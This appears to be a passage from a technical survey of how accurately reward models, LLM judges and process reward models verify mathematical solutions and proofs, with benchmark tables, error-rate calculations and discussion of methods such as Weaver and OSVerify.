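RewardMATH has its own style problem, since GPT-4 wrote every correct solution but could have written only some of the wrong ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several reward models that score below the 10% expected from guessing. GRM-gemma-2B scored 5.0%. With about 500 problems, that is more than three standard errors below chance, so the model probably penalizes some feature that the correct solutions share. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored 7.0%.

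Most LLM judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH when they marked each solution separately, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same mark.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of models optimised against the reward models, while RewardBench scores showed almost no correlation. In best-of-N tests, reward models with higher RewardMATH scores also suffered less from overoptimisation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top reward models. A follow-up by the RewardMATH group, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, concludes that existing benchmarks in general correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised models.

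By the end of 2024, two large reward models trained for maths had reached about 69% on RewardMATH. Both scores are close to those in the third column of the table, so there is little difference left that the tests' differing styles could explain. *AceMath* trained its reward model on solutions sampled from 14 language models and on short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems, so that the model would also learn to judge brief answers.

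### RewardBench 2 and later tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced its predecessor's maths part with 183 new problems. They come from real chatbot conversations that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, and range from middle-school geometry and physics to college calculus and chemistry. Each problem has one correct and three incorrect solutions, all written by language models, so random guessing would score 25%. Majority voting supplied provisional labels, and the team then checked every item by hand.

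These are some of the maths scores from June 2025:

| Model | Type | Correct solution ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 85.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 74.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.8% |

With 183 problems, each score has a standard error of two to four percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over the best reward model is probably real, but the order of the next three models is uncertain. The Skywork reward model had the highest average across all six parts of the benchmark, so its weaker maths result reflects the subject more than the model's general quality.

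The judges' reported results are weak evidence about thresholds. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge both to pick the best of the four solutions and to rate a single solution, then reported the better result. A judge that does well only when it sees all four solutions has no score to compare with a threshold.

Another part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, comes closer to testing a score threshold. Each of its 102 questions has several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, in which case some threshold separates them. But this threshold can differ from question to question, and the questions lack most of what makes a maths problem difficult.

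Two papers reuse the benchmark in ways that make their scores hard to compare with those in the table. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the choice among four solutions but uses 100 maths problems to develop its method and tests on the remaining 83. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each problem into three pairs. A model that ranks the correct solution first on 77.6% of problems wins all three pairs on those problems and at most two on each of the others, so its pairwise score could be anywhere from 77.6% to 92.5%.

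### AUC and best-of-N on competition problems

Frick and colleagues measured AUC directly. They had four language models answer problems from the MATH dataset 32 times each, and used a symbolic solver to check the answers against the key. They dropped problems that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and kept up to 128 of the rest for each model. For the pairwise test, they drew five pairs from each set of 32 responses, each with one right and one wrong response.

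| Reward model | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly | Best-of-N score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.760 | 79% | 60.7% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.718 | 73% | 55.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.678 | 70% | 50.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.659 | 71% | 50.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.582 | 63% | 46.2% |
| Baseline that uses only length | 0.528 | 50% | 34.9% |

In these pairs, both responses come from the same language model, so a reward model can't identify the wrong one by its author or by a deliberately planted error. ArmoRM got only 71% of them right, compared with 98.7% of the RewardBench pairs.

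Every problem in this test had correct responses among the 32, so perfect selection from the full set would have scored 100%, but the best reward model scored about 61%. The filter makes the test harder than ordinary use because it removes the problems on which nearly every response is right.

Before pooling the problems, Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores for each one so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This removes any offset between problems, but it also means that every threshold accepts at least one response to each problem. The AUC column is therefore not quite the AUC of a fixed threshold on the raw scores, which could be higher or lower.

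With an AUC of 0.76, a strict threshold would probably reject most correct responses. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses followed bell curves of equal width, their centres would be about one standard deviation apart. A threshold with an FPR of 4% would then accept 23% of the correct responses, compared with 40% in the running example. At a base accuracy of 0.2, its precision would be 0.59. Real scores may have a different shape, so a developer would have to measure the ROC curve at low FPRs.

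The accuracy of LLM judges depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response in 86% of pairs, more than any reward model, but with one from AlpacaEval it managed only 63%. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 81% to 64%. An error rate measured with one prompt therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for the same model.

#### The comparison with majority voting

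For problems with a final answer, a reward model also has to beat majority voting, which needs no verifier. *AceMath* compared the two on seven datasets. For each problem, it collected 64 responses from eight language models, then drew eight of those responses at random and repeated the draw 100 times.

| Selection from eight responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
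| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95.6% | 74.2% | 39.1% | 62.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 95.3% | 79.0% | 40.5% | 62.5% |
| Majority vote | 96.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.6% | 86.6% | 47.2% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.2% | 86.7% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 98.9% | 91.8% | 59.0% | 77.2% |

The general-purpose reward models did worse than the vote, even though about half of the Skywork model's training data was mathematical. The best specialised model closed 37% of the gap between the vote and perfect selection. The differences are small on grade-school problems, because most responses are right, and grow as the problems get harder.

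Some process reward models also did worse than majority voting. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested several open models on eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Majority voting averaged 70.2% over seven datasets, while three of the reward models averaged between 66.6% and 69.4%. The method of combining step scores made more difference than it did for Lightman and colleagues. On science questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, one model scored 83.4% when it ranked responses by the product of their step scores and 67.1% when it used only the last step's score.

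*AceMath* also tested cross-entropy in place of the Bradley–Terry training loss, which lowered the average of its largest reward model from 69.5% to 68.7%. Cross-entropy makes scores comparable across problems, so this drop of less than one point in ranking performance may be worthwhile for a developer who needs a threshold.

### Accept and reject rates of eight judges

The best data on actual verdicts come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who released 100 answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The release includes yes-or-no verdicts from the eight LLM judges in Iyengar's earlier analysis. In that analysis, the judges on average accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

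These rates give a Youden's J of 0.42, but they make a weak filter. An accepted answer has only 1.8 times the odds of being right that it had before. At a base accuracy of 0.2, precision is

0.931 × 0.2 / (0.931 × 0.2 + 0.507 × 0.8) = 0.31,

so more than two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. At a base accuracy of 0.8, the same formula gives 0.88. The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same at both base accuracies, and on harder problems they may well be worse.

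The generator's base accuracy on MATH-500 was 78%. Returning a random accepted answer raised it to about 81%, but majority voting over all 100 answers reached 83%.

#### When more judges help

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but these eight often made the same ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

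Iyengar shows that majority voting among judges lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct answers. In the proof's example of how this can happen, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it passes every answer that a judge is more likely than not to accept.

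What this does to precision depends on the correct answers. The table shows two cases at a base accuracy of 0.4:

| How judges treat correct answers | Correct accepted, one call | Correct accepted, large panel | Precision, one call | Precision, large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept 90% of them, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Accept each one 60% of the time | 60% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.53 |

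On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems and changed measured accuracy by at most 0.3 points either way. On the GPQA science questions, the same method accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four sampled answers and by 3.3 points with 16, compared with the 4.8-point gain reported earlier for 64.

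The reason the two datasets differ is unclear. Wrong answers to MATH-500 problems may often come with a plausible derivation containing one slip that many judges miss, while on GPQA the judges may more often be uncertain and make different guesses.

A stricter vote would do better than a majority on MATH-500. If an answer had to be accepted by at least six of the eight judges, a third of the wrong answers would pass, along with at least 82% of the correct ones. Correct answers get 0.55 rejections on average, so at most 18% of them can have three or more.

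| Rule | TPR | FPR | Precision at 0.2 | Precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge | 93.1% | 50.7% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Majority of nine calls | 95.5% | 53.4% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| At least six of eight judges | at least 82% | about 33% | at least 0.38 | at least 0.91 |

The number of votes is a score, and a majority is one possible threshold on it. At a base accuracy of 0.2, most answers that pass the stricter rule are still wrong, because it can't remove the wrong answers that nearly every judge accepts.

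### How Weaver weights its verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system, Weaver, that combines up to 33 reward models and LLM judges and gives more weight to the better ones. With plenty of labelled answers, finding the weights would be simple. Weaver instead estimates most of what it needs from the pattern of agreement between verifiers, in five steps:

1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1.
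2. Turn the scores into accept or reject votes with a threshold, which a few labelled questions help to set.
3. Drop verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the estimated base accuracy.
4. Estimate the TPR and FPR of each remaining verifier from how often it accepts and how often it agrees with the others.
5. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and return the answer with the highest probability.

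The fourth step works without labels because two verifiers that both track the truth agree more often than chance. If their mistakes are independent, then for verifiers i and j

P(both accept) − P(i accepts) · P(j accepts) = π(1 − π) · J_i · J_j.

Solving for J requires at least three verifiers, which give three equations with three unknowns, because two verifiers give only one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the base accuracy is 0.5 and the left-hand side is 0.06 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.03 for 1 and 3, and 0.02 for 2 and 3. Then J is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for verifiers 1, 2 and 3. Each verifier's J and overall acceptance rate determine its TPR and FPR, by the formulas given earlier for hand-built verifiers. Reversing the sign of every J would also solve the equations, so the method must assume that most verifiers are better than chance. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once by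 gradient descent.

In the last step, each accepting vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by TPR / FPR, and each rejecting vote multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). A verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 4 when it accepts. Three weak verifiers, each with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, multiply them by only 3.4 when all three accept, so the good verifier can outvote them.

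#### Results

The table shows the accuracy of selecting one of 100 answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% |

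On MATH-500, Weaver closed two thirds of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. The plain average of ten reward models did worse than taking the first answer, so how verifiers are weighted and filtered matters more than how many there are. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard problems.

Accuracy depended heavily on the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5 for every reward model, it was 88.1% on MATH-500 and 52.0% on GPQA. Setting the threshold with labels for 5% of the questions raised accuracy to 92.4% and 72.7%, and using more labels gave no further improvement. The labelled questions came from the test set, which may inflate the results slightly.

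Which verifiers to drop also depended on base accuracy. A lenient verifier can be accurate when most answers are right but is much less useful when most are wrong. Dropping the verifiers that accepted most answers reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.4% to 83.4% but raised it on GPQA from 52.0% to 69.7%.

Votes don't show how high each score was. A logistic regression that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained on labelled answers reached 97.2% on MATH-500 with the original scores and 93.1% with votes. With few labels, votes were more robust because different verifiers use different scoring scales.

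Weaver's GPQA result is less certain than its MATH-500 result. Iyengar selected answers by the combined scores in the public release and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, depending on the number of candidate answers, in line with the original paper. On GPQA he got about 43%, far below the paper's 72.1%. The released scores may come from a version with different thresholds or filtering, since changing these alone moved the GPQA result by about 20 points.

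Shared mistakes also cause problems for the method itself. If two verifiers accept the same wrong answers, they agree more often than independent verifiers would, and the equations overestimate their accuracy. The final probabilities are then too confident. Three copies of a verifier that multiplies the odds by 4 would together multiply them by 64, although the extra two add no information. This matters more for a threshold on Weaver's probability than for picking the best answer, so a threshold would need its own check on labelled answers.

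Running all the verifiers takes far more compute than running one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's output. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for verification. They trained it on 80% of the questions in a dataset and tested it on the rest, so the result doesn't show how well the small model would work on a different kind of problem.

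### Why verifiers accept wrong answers

The RewardBench results suggest that one cause is reward models' sensitivity to the form of a solution as well as its content. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues test this by rewriting reward models' inputs in ways that should not change which response is better, and they suspect that part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks comes from overfitting. Length alone is a poor explanation, at least on Frick and colleagues' MATH responses, where it predicted correctness barely better than chance. Other features of form, such as the amount of detail or the layout of the steps, are harder to isolate.

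*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from the input of several leading reward models had little effect on their scores and best-of-N choices. Removing some of the reasoning steps had a much larger effect. The paper concludes that the scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent and complete than on whether it solves the problem.

This suggests a specific kind of false positive, in which the solution correctly answers a misread question. If a solution misreads "at least three" as "exactly three" but makes no other mistake, it is still coherent, so a reward model that makes little use of the question would tend to accept it. However, the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a full solution usually reveals what the question was, so leaving the question out may remove little information. The same paper found that reward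 models do react when the question and the solution are inconsistent.

#### The judge's own mathematical ability

A verifier may also fail because it can't do the mathematics. Du and colleagues tested whether models that solve more problems are better at evaluating solutions. Across eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, scores on the MATH test set and RewardMATH had a correlation of 0.83.

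In this experiment, Du and colleagues scored each solution by the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of the final answer, given the question and the preceding reasoning, instead of asking the model for a verdict. The score is high when the answer is a likely continuation of the reasoning under the model. On RewardMATH, they selected the solution with the highest score.

With only eight models, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.97. The models also come from two families, so they are not fully independent. Larger models did not always score higher on RewardMATH, where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.2% and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 38.5%.

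The way of extracting a judgement mattered at least as much as the model. These are RewardMATH scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | RewardMATH |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution text | 2.1% |
| Reward model trained on the model's own labelled solutions | 6.8% |
| Mark from a prompted judge | 13.3% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct | 16.6% |
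| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |
| Probability of the final answer, after further training | 38.7% |

The prompted judge gave high scores too readily and often gave several solutions the same whole-number score. The probability of the entire text did worst, probably because most words in a solution are unrelated to whether it is right. The further training used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for which the model's confidence differed most.

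Confidence in the final answer can also miss errors. If an early mistake leads logically to a wrong result, that result can still get a high probability because it follows from the reasoning. The method also requires a short final answer.

*AceMath* provides separate evidence that a reward model's mathematical ability matters. It compares reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. More data improved every model on GSM8K, but on OlympiadBench and college-level science questions it improved the larger models and hardly helped the smallest. More labels can teach a small model to recognise mistakes in arithmetic, but apparently not in mathematics beyond its ability.

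This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained to reason at length, led the maths part of RewardBench 2 without any training as a reward model. A verifier can also make up for some missing ability by running code, as the AgentV-RL verifier described earlier does. Running code can catch a wrong calculation, but it won't catch a misread question if the verifier writes the code from the same misreading.

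## How well models judge reasoning steps and proofs

A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning does little harm when only the answer matters, but more when developers train another model on the solution.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning. They collected 204 competition problems, and two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning with the official solutions at hand. Three further experts then reviewed each judgement in turn. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. These are the counts for the 146 problems with a final answer:

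| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Right answer, sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the right answers came from faulty reasoning. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that are flawed, but in its table that figure is the share of right answers with sound reasoning (30 of 52). None of the 13 right answers to IMO problems was soundly argued, though with so few cases the true share of sound arguments could be as high as 20%. The grading was strict, so a model failed if it worked out a few small cases and guessed the general result from the pattern, even when its final number was right.

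In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a somewhat more lenient standard. Their annotators also read each solution step by step, but could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. They looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The solutions came from Llama and Qwen models and covered 100 MATH problems, 90 problems from the American competition AIME, and 100 olympiad problems.

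In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered an AIME problem correctly without doing any of the calculations. Its seven headed steps only described what it would calculate. In another, a Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847 but still got the right answer, 3.

Faulty reasoning behind right answers became more common as the problems got harder. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher rates of it than the Qwen models trained for maths, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the largest Llama. Drawing up to 256 samples and selecting with a reward model didn't remove the problem. Faulty reasoning affected pass@N most, because a single lucky answer among N counts as a success. Part of the gap between best-of-N and pass@N therefore consists of solutions that no verifier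 should accept, so a better verifier shouldn't close the whole gap.

### How wrong labels distort the error rates

An answer key makes errors when used as a verifier of reasoning. In the data from Guo and colleagues, it accepts all 58 sound solutions and 59 of the 88 unsound ones, so its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0.67. Wang, Yang and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of right answers that have faulty reasoning, which is one minus the key's precision. By that definition, the rate in the data from Guo and colleagues is 0.50.

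Suppose someone tests a reward model on these 146 solutions using the answer key, and the model accepts 90% of the sound solutions, 60% of the unsound ones with a right answer and 20% of those with a wrong answer.

| | Measured with the answer key | Measured by soundness |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The measured FPR is too low because it covers only the 29 solutions with a wrong answer. The key counts the other 59 unsound solutions as correct, although they are the harder ones to catch. In general,

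true FPR = (1 − w) · FPR(wrong answer) + w · FPR(right answer, faulty reasoning),

where w is the share of unsound solutions that have a right answer, here 0.67. The key also makes a good verifier look bad. One that accepted exactly the 58 sound solutions would get a measured TPR of only 0.50.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when an answer checker rejects a right answer in an unusual format. This raises the measured FPR, and the effect is larger for stronger generators. In the running example, the strict threshold has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.04. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, the measured FPR is 0.05 at a base accuracy of 0.2. At a base accuracy of 0.8 it is 0.14, because 80 of every 280 responses labelled wrong are in fact right.

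### Turning step scores into one verdict

A process reward model scores each step, so it should be better placed to notice faulty reasoning behind a right answer. To accept or reject the whole solution, a developer has to combine the step scores and apply a threshold. Three common rules take the lowest score, the product of all scores, or the score of the last step. In this made-up example they produce three different rankings:

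| Solution | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on each of 12 steps | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The product penalises A for its length. The last-step rule can't separate B from C, although C contains a step that is almost certainly wrong. Changing the rule reorders the solutions and so produces a different ROC curve, while changing the threshold γ only moves the verifier along the same curve.

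If the step scores are probabilities, their product is at most the lowest score, which is at most the last score. At the same γ, the product rule therefore accepts a subset of what the lowest-score rule accepts, and the lowest-score rule accepts a subset of what the last-step rule accepts. Switching from the last step to the lowest score without changing γ can lower the TPR and the FPR or leave them the same, but it can't raise either.

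*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how much requiring every step to pass changes the two rates. Its 80 problems come from recent olympiads and the Putnam competition, and most ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

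On single steps, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a TPR of 89.5% and an FPR of 77.9%, so it accepted most wrong steps. When every step had to pass, its TPR for whole solutions was 55.6% and its FPR was 22.0%. A wrong solution contains about five wrong steps on average, so a verifier has several chances to reject it. But a correct solution passes only if the verifier accepts every step. If the verdicts were independent, only about 36% of correct solutions of average length would pass. The actual TPR is higher, probably because wrong rejections cluster in certain solutions. It is also uncertain, because the reported percentages fit a subset with only 18 correct solutions.

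It is harder to use the same score threshold for solutions of different lengths. If a step verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, 82% of correct ten-step solutions pass but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, made it common to test verifiers on finding the first wrong step in a solution or reporting that there is none. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which the verifier finds no error and the share of incorrect solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues call this balanced F1.

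The problems in ProcessBench range from GSM8K to olympiad level, but only about a tenth are open-ended. PRMBench, from 2025, labels every step, but a language model inserted the errors into correct solutions. Hard2Verify uses errors that strong models made in their own solutions, and scores on it are much lower. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% on ProcessBench and 37.3% on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0% and 2.5%.

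| Verifier on *Hard2Verify* | No error found in correct solutions | First error found in incorrect solutions | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.9% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Llama reported no error for almost every solution, right or wrong. The language models in this table name a step directly, so they need no threshold. For the process reward models, Pandit and colleagues took the first step that scored below a threshold as the error, and they tuned the threshold as ProcessBench did. Randomly guessing the first wrong step among about nine would score far below 50%, so scores under 50% can still reflect some skill. The paper describes 50% as the level of random guessing, but that applies to yes-or-no verdicts.

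The prompt again made a large difference. When Pandit and colleagues had the verifier judge every step and took the first one it rejected, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5% to 62.8% and GPT-5's from 69.7% to 75.7%, but the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%.

Guo and colleagues also had a language model check each step separately, with the rest of the solution as context. Their F1 score treats flawed solutions as the positive class, so it combines the share of flawed solutions that the model rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, checking steps separately raised the score from 75.9% to 83.4%. The 75.9% is less impressive than it looks, because rejecting all 146 solutions that have a final answer would score 75.2% on them.

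### Step scores outside mathematics

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute that step scores work better in general, which results like those of Lightman and colleagues had led many researchers to expect. They compared four types of reward model, using the same base models and training data. The models scored either the whole solution or its steps, and they either output a number directly or wrote a critique first. For the models that wrote critiques, the score was the probability of "yes" as the final verdict, averaged over several critiques.

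Lee and colleagues first trained reward models for mathematics on the human step labels from PRM800K. Among models that output a number directly, those that scored each step did better than those that scored the whole solution. Models that write out their judgment did better than both, and among these, the ones that judged whole solutions were slightly ahead. Lee and colleagues then trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects from law to physics, with step labels from a language model. On this test, the two types that output a number directly performed about equally, the model that wrote out judgments of each step did worse, and the one that wrote out a judgment of the whole solution did best. In both settings, they measured accept and reject verdicts at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and measured best-of-N separately.

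They give several reasons for the weakness of step scores:

- Process reward models learn from data in which everything after the first mistake counts as wrong, so they tend to reject solutions that make a mistake and then recover.
- Errors in the step scores accumulate. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected squared error of the log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while for whole-solution scores it stays bounded.
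- Step labels written by a language model are noisy. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in the maths data, the direct step-scoring model got much worse.
- To train the writing models, they kept only critiques that agreed with the labels. For step critiques this removed many long solutions, so the training data no longer resembled the test data.

Across 14 subjects, the writing model that scored steps tended to gain less over majority voting where solutions were longer on average (correlation −0.61). The direct model that scored steps showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). With so few subjects, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. Taking the minimum, average, product or last of the step scores gave nearly the same results, whereas in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* the choice moved one model's score by 16 points.

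Lee and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, which favors whole-solution scores. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench cases, the solution contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. Process reward models did especially badly on these cases because they rejected many of them. Rejecting a solution was an error if the mistake was later corrected, but a teacher would also have rejected a solution in which two mistakes cancelled out. The comparison therefore shows which scores better predict a right answer, and the scores could rank differently on proofs.

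*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model to judge whether each step fits logically with its context, instead of whether it is correct by the standards of one subject, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics. But a step can fit its context and still be false, so this approach seems better suited to choosing among answers than to certifying an argument.

The best type of verifier in the 14-subject comparison also needs the most compute. Writing ten critiques of a solution took 0.057 seconds, over a hundred times as long as scoring it directly.

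### Grading full proofs

A language model can grade final answers almost perfectly when it has the reference answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers to 400 olympiad problems with the reference answers. On 800 human-checked responses, it accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

Proofs were much harder to judge. Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions to olympiad problems that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Models saw only the problem and the solution, and assigned each solution one of four grades: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The grades were about equally common, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, o3, reached 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.3%. These accuracies don't separate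 false accepts from false rejects. They also treat mixing up partial and incorrect as an error, although it wouldn't change an accept or reject verdict.

The same paper reports a much better result for a grader that also received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Mistakes can cancel out in averages over 30 problems, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single proof. Luong and colleagues found that this grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and penalised unusual but correct proofs, and they recommend using it alongside human graders.

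*Hard2Verify* allows a direct count of both errors, because 42 of its 200 solutions were labelled correct. Each verifier in this table judged every step and accepted a solution only if all steps passed:

| Verifier | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 9.5% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11.9% | 20.3% | 54% |
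| o3 | 9.5% | 24.1% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 41.1% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 25% |

The weaker verifiers err almost entirely by accepting flawed reasoning. Pandit and colleagues describe a typical case in which a solution stated a general identity but proved it for only one value, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

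Increasing reasoning effort improved verification more than majority voting did. On single steps, gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 rose from 59.7% at low effort to 70.9% at high effort, while a majority vote of up to 16 low-effort verdicts gave almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so several low-effort checks can't replace a more thorough one.

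Even expert labels contain mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* re-examined the *Hard2Verify* solutions and changed five of the 42 labelled correct to incorrect, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, contained the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. One wide rectangle above two narrow ones satisfies the problem's conditions and is a counterexample.

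GPT-5, the best verifier, can't be measured precisely without better labels, because five labelling errors are enough to change its result. It rejected six of the 42 solutions labelled correct, which gives a TPR of 86%. If those six include all five mislabelled solutions, its true TPR is 97%. If they include none, its true TPR is 84%, and it also accepted five more bad proofs than the table shows.

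The standard a proof must meet is partly a choice. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the grader to reject a proof for a single missing case, or for applying a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. With a more lenient prompt, the grader would accept a proof with a gap that any competent reader could fill. Changing the wording shifts the balance between false accepts and false rejects, as changing a threshold does, but wording has no numerical scale, so a developer can't adjust it in small steps.

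### Proposing errors, then checking them

A judge that reads a whole proof has to find an error and decide whether it is serious. OSVerify, the method in *One-Sided Verification*, separates these tasks on the premise that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one.

1. A language model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, and splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. With the full proof, this gives up to seven pieces of text.
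2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It sees the problem and the whole proof but concentrates on that piece. Each proposed error must point to a specific claim and explain how it could invalidate the proof.
3. A validator examines one proposed error at a time, again with the whole proof in view. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times.
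4. The proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one proposed error receives. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

If three proposed errors in a proof get 2, 13 and 0 votes, the proof scores 13, the highest count. It is rejected at a threshold of 12 but goes to a human expert at a threshold of 15.

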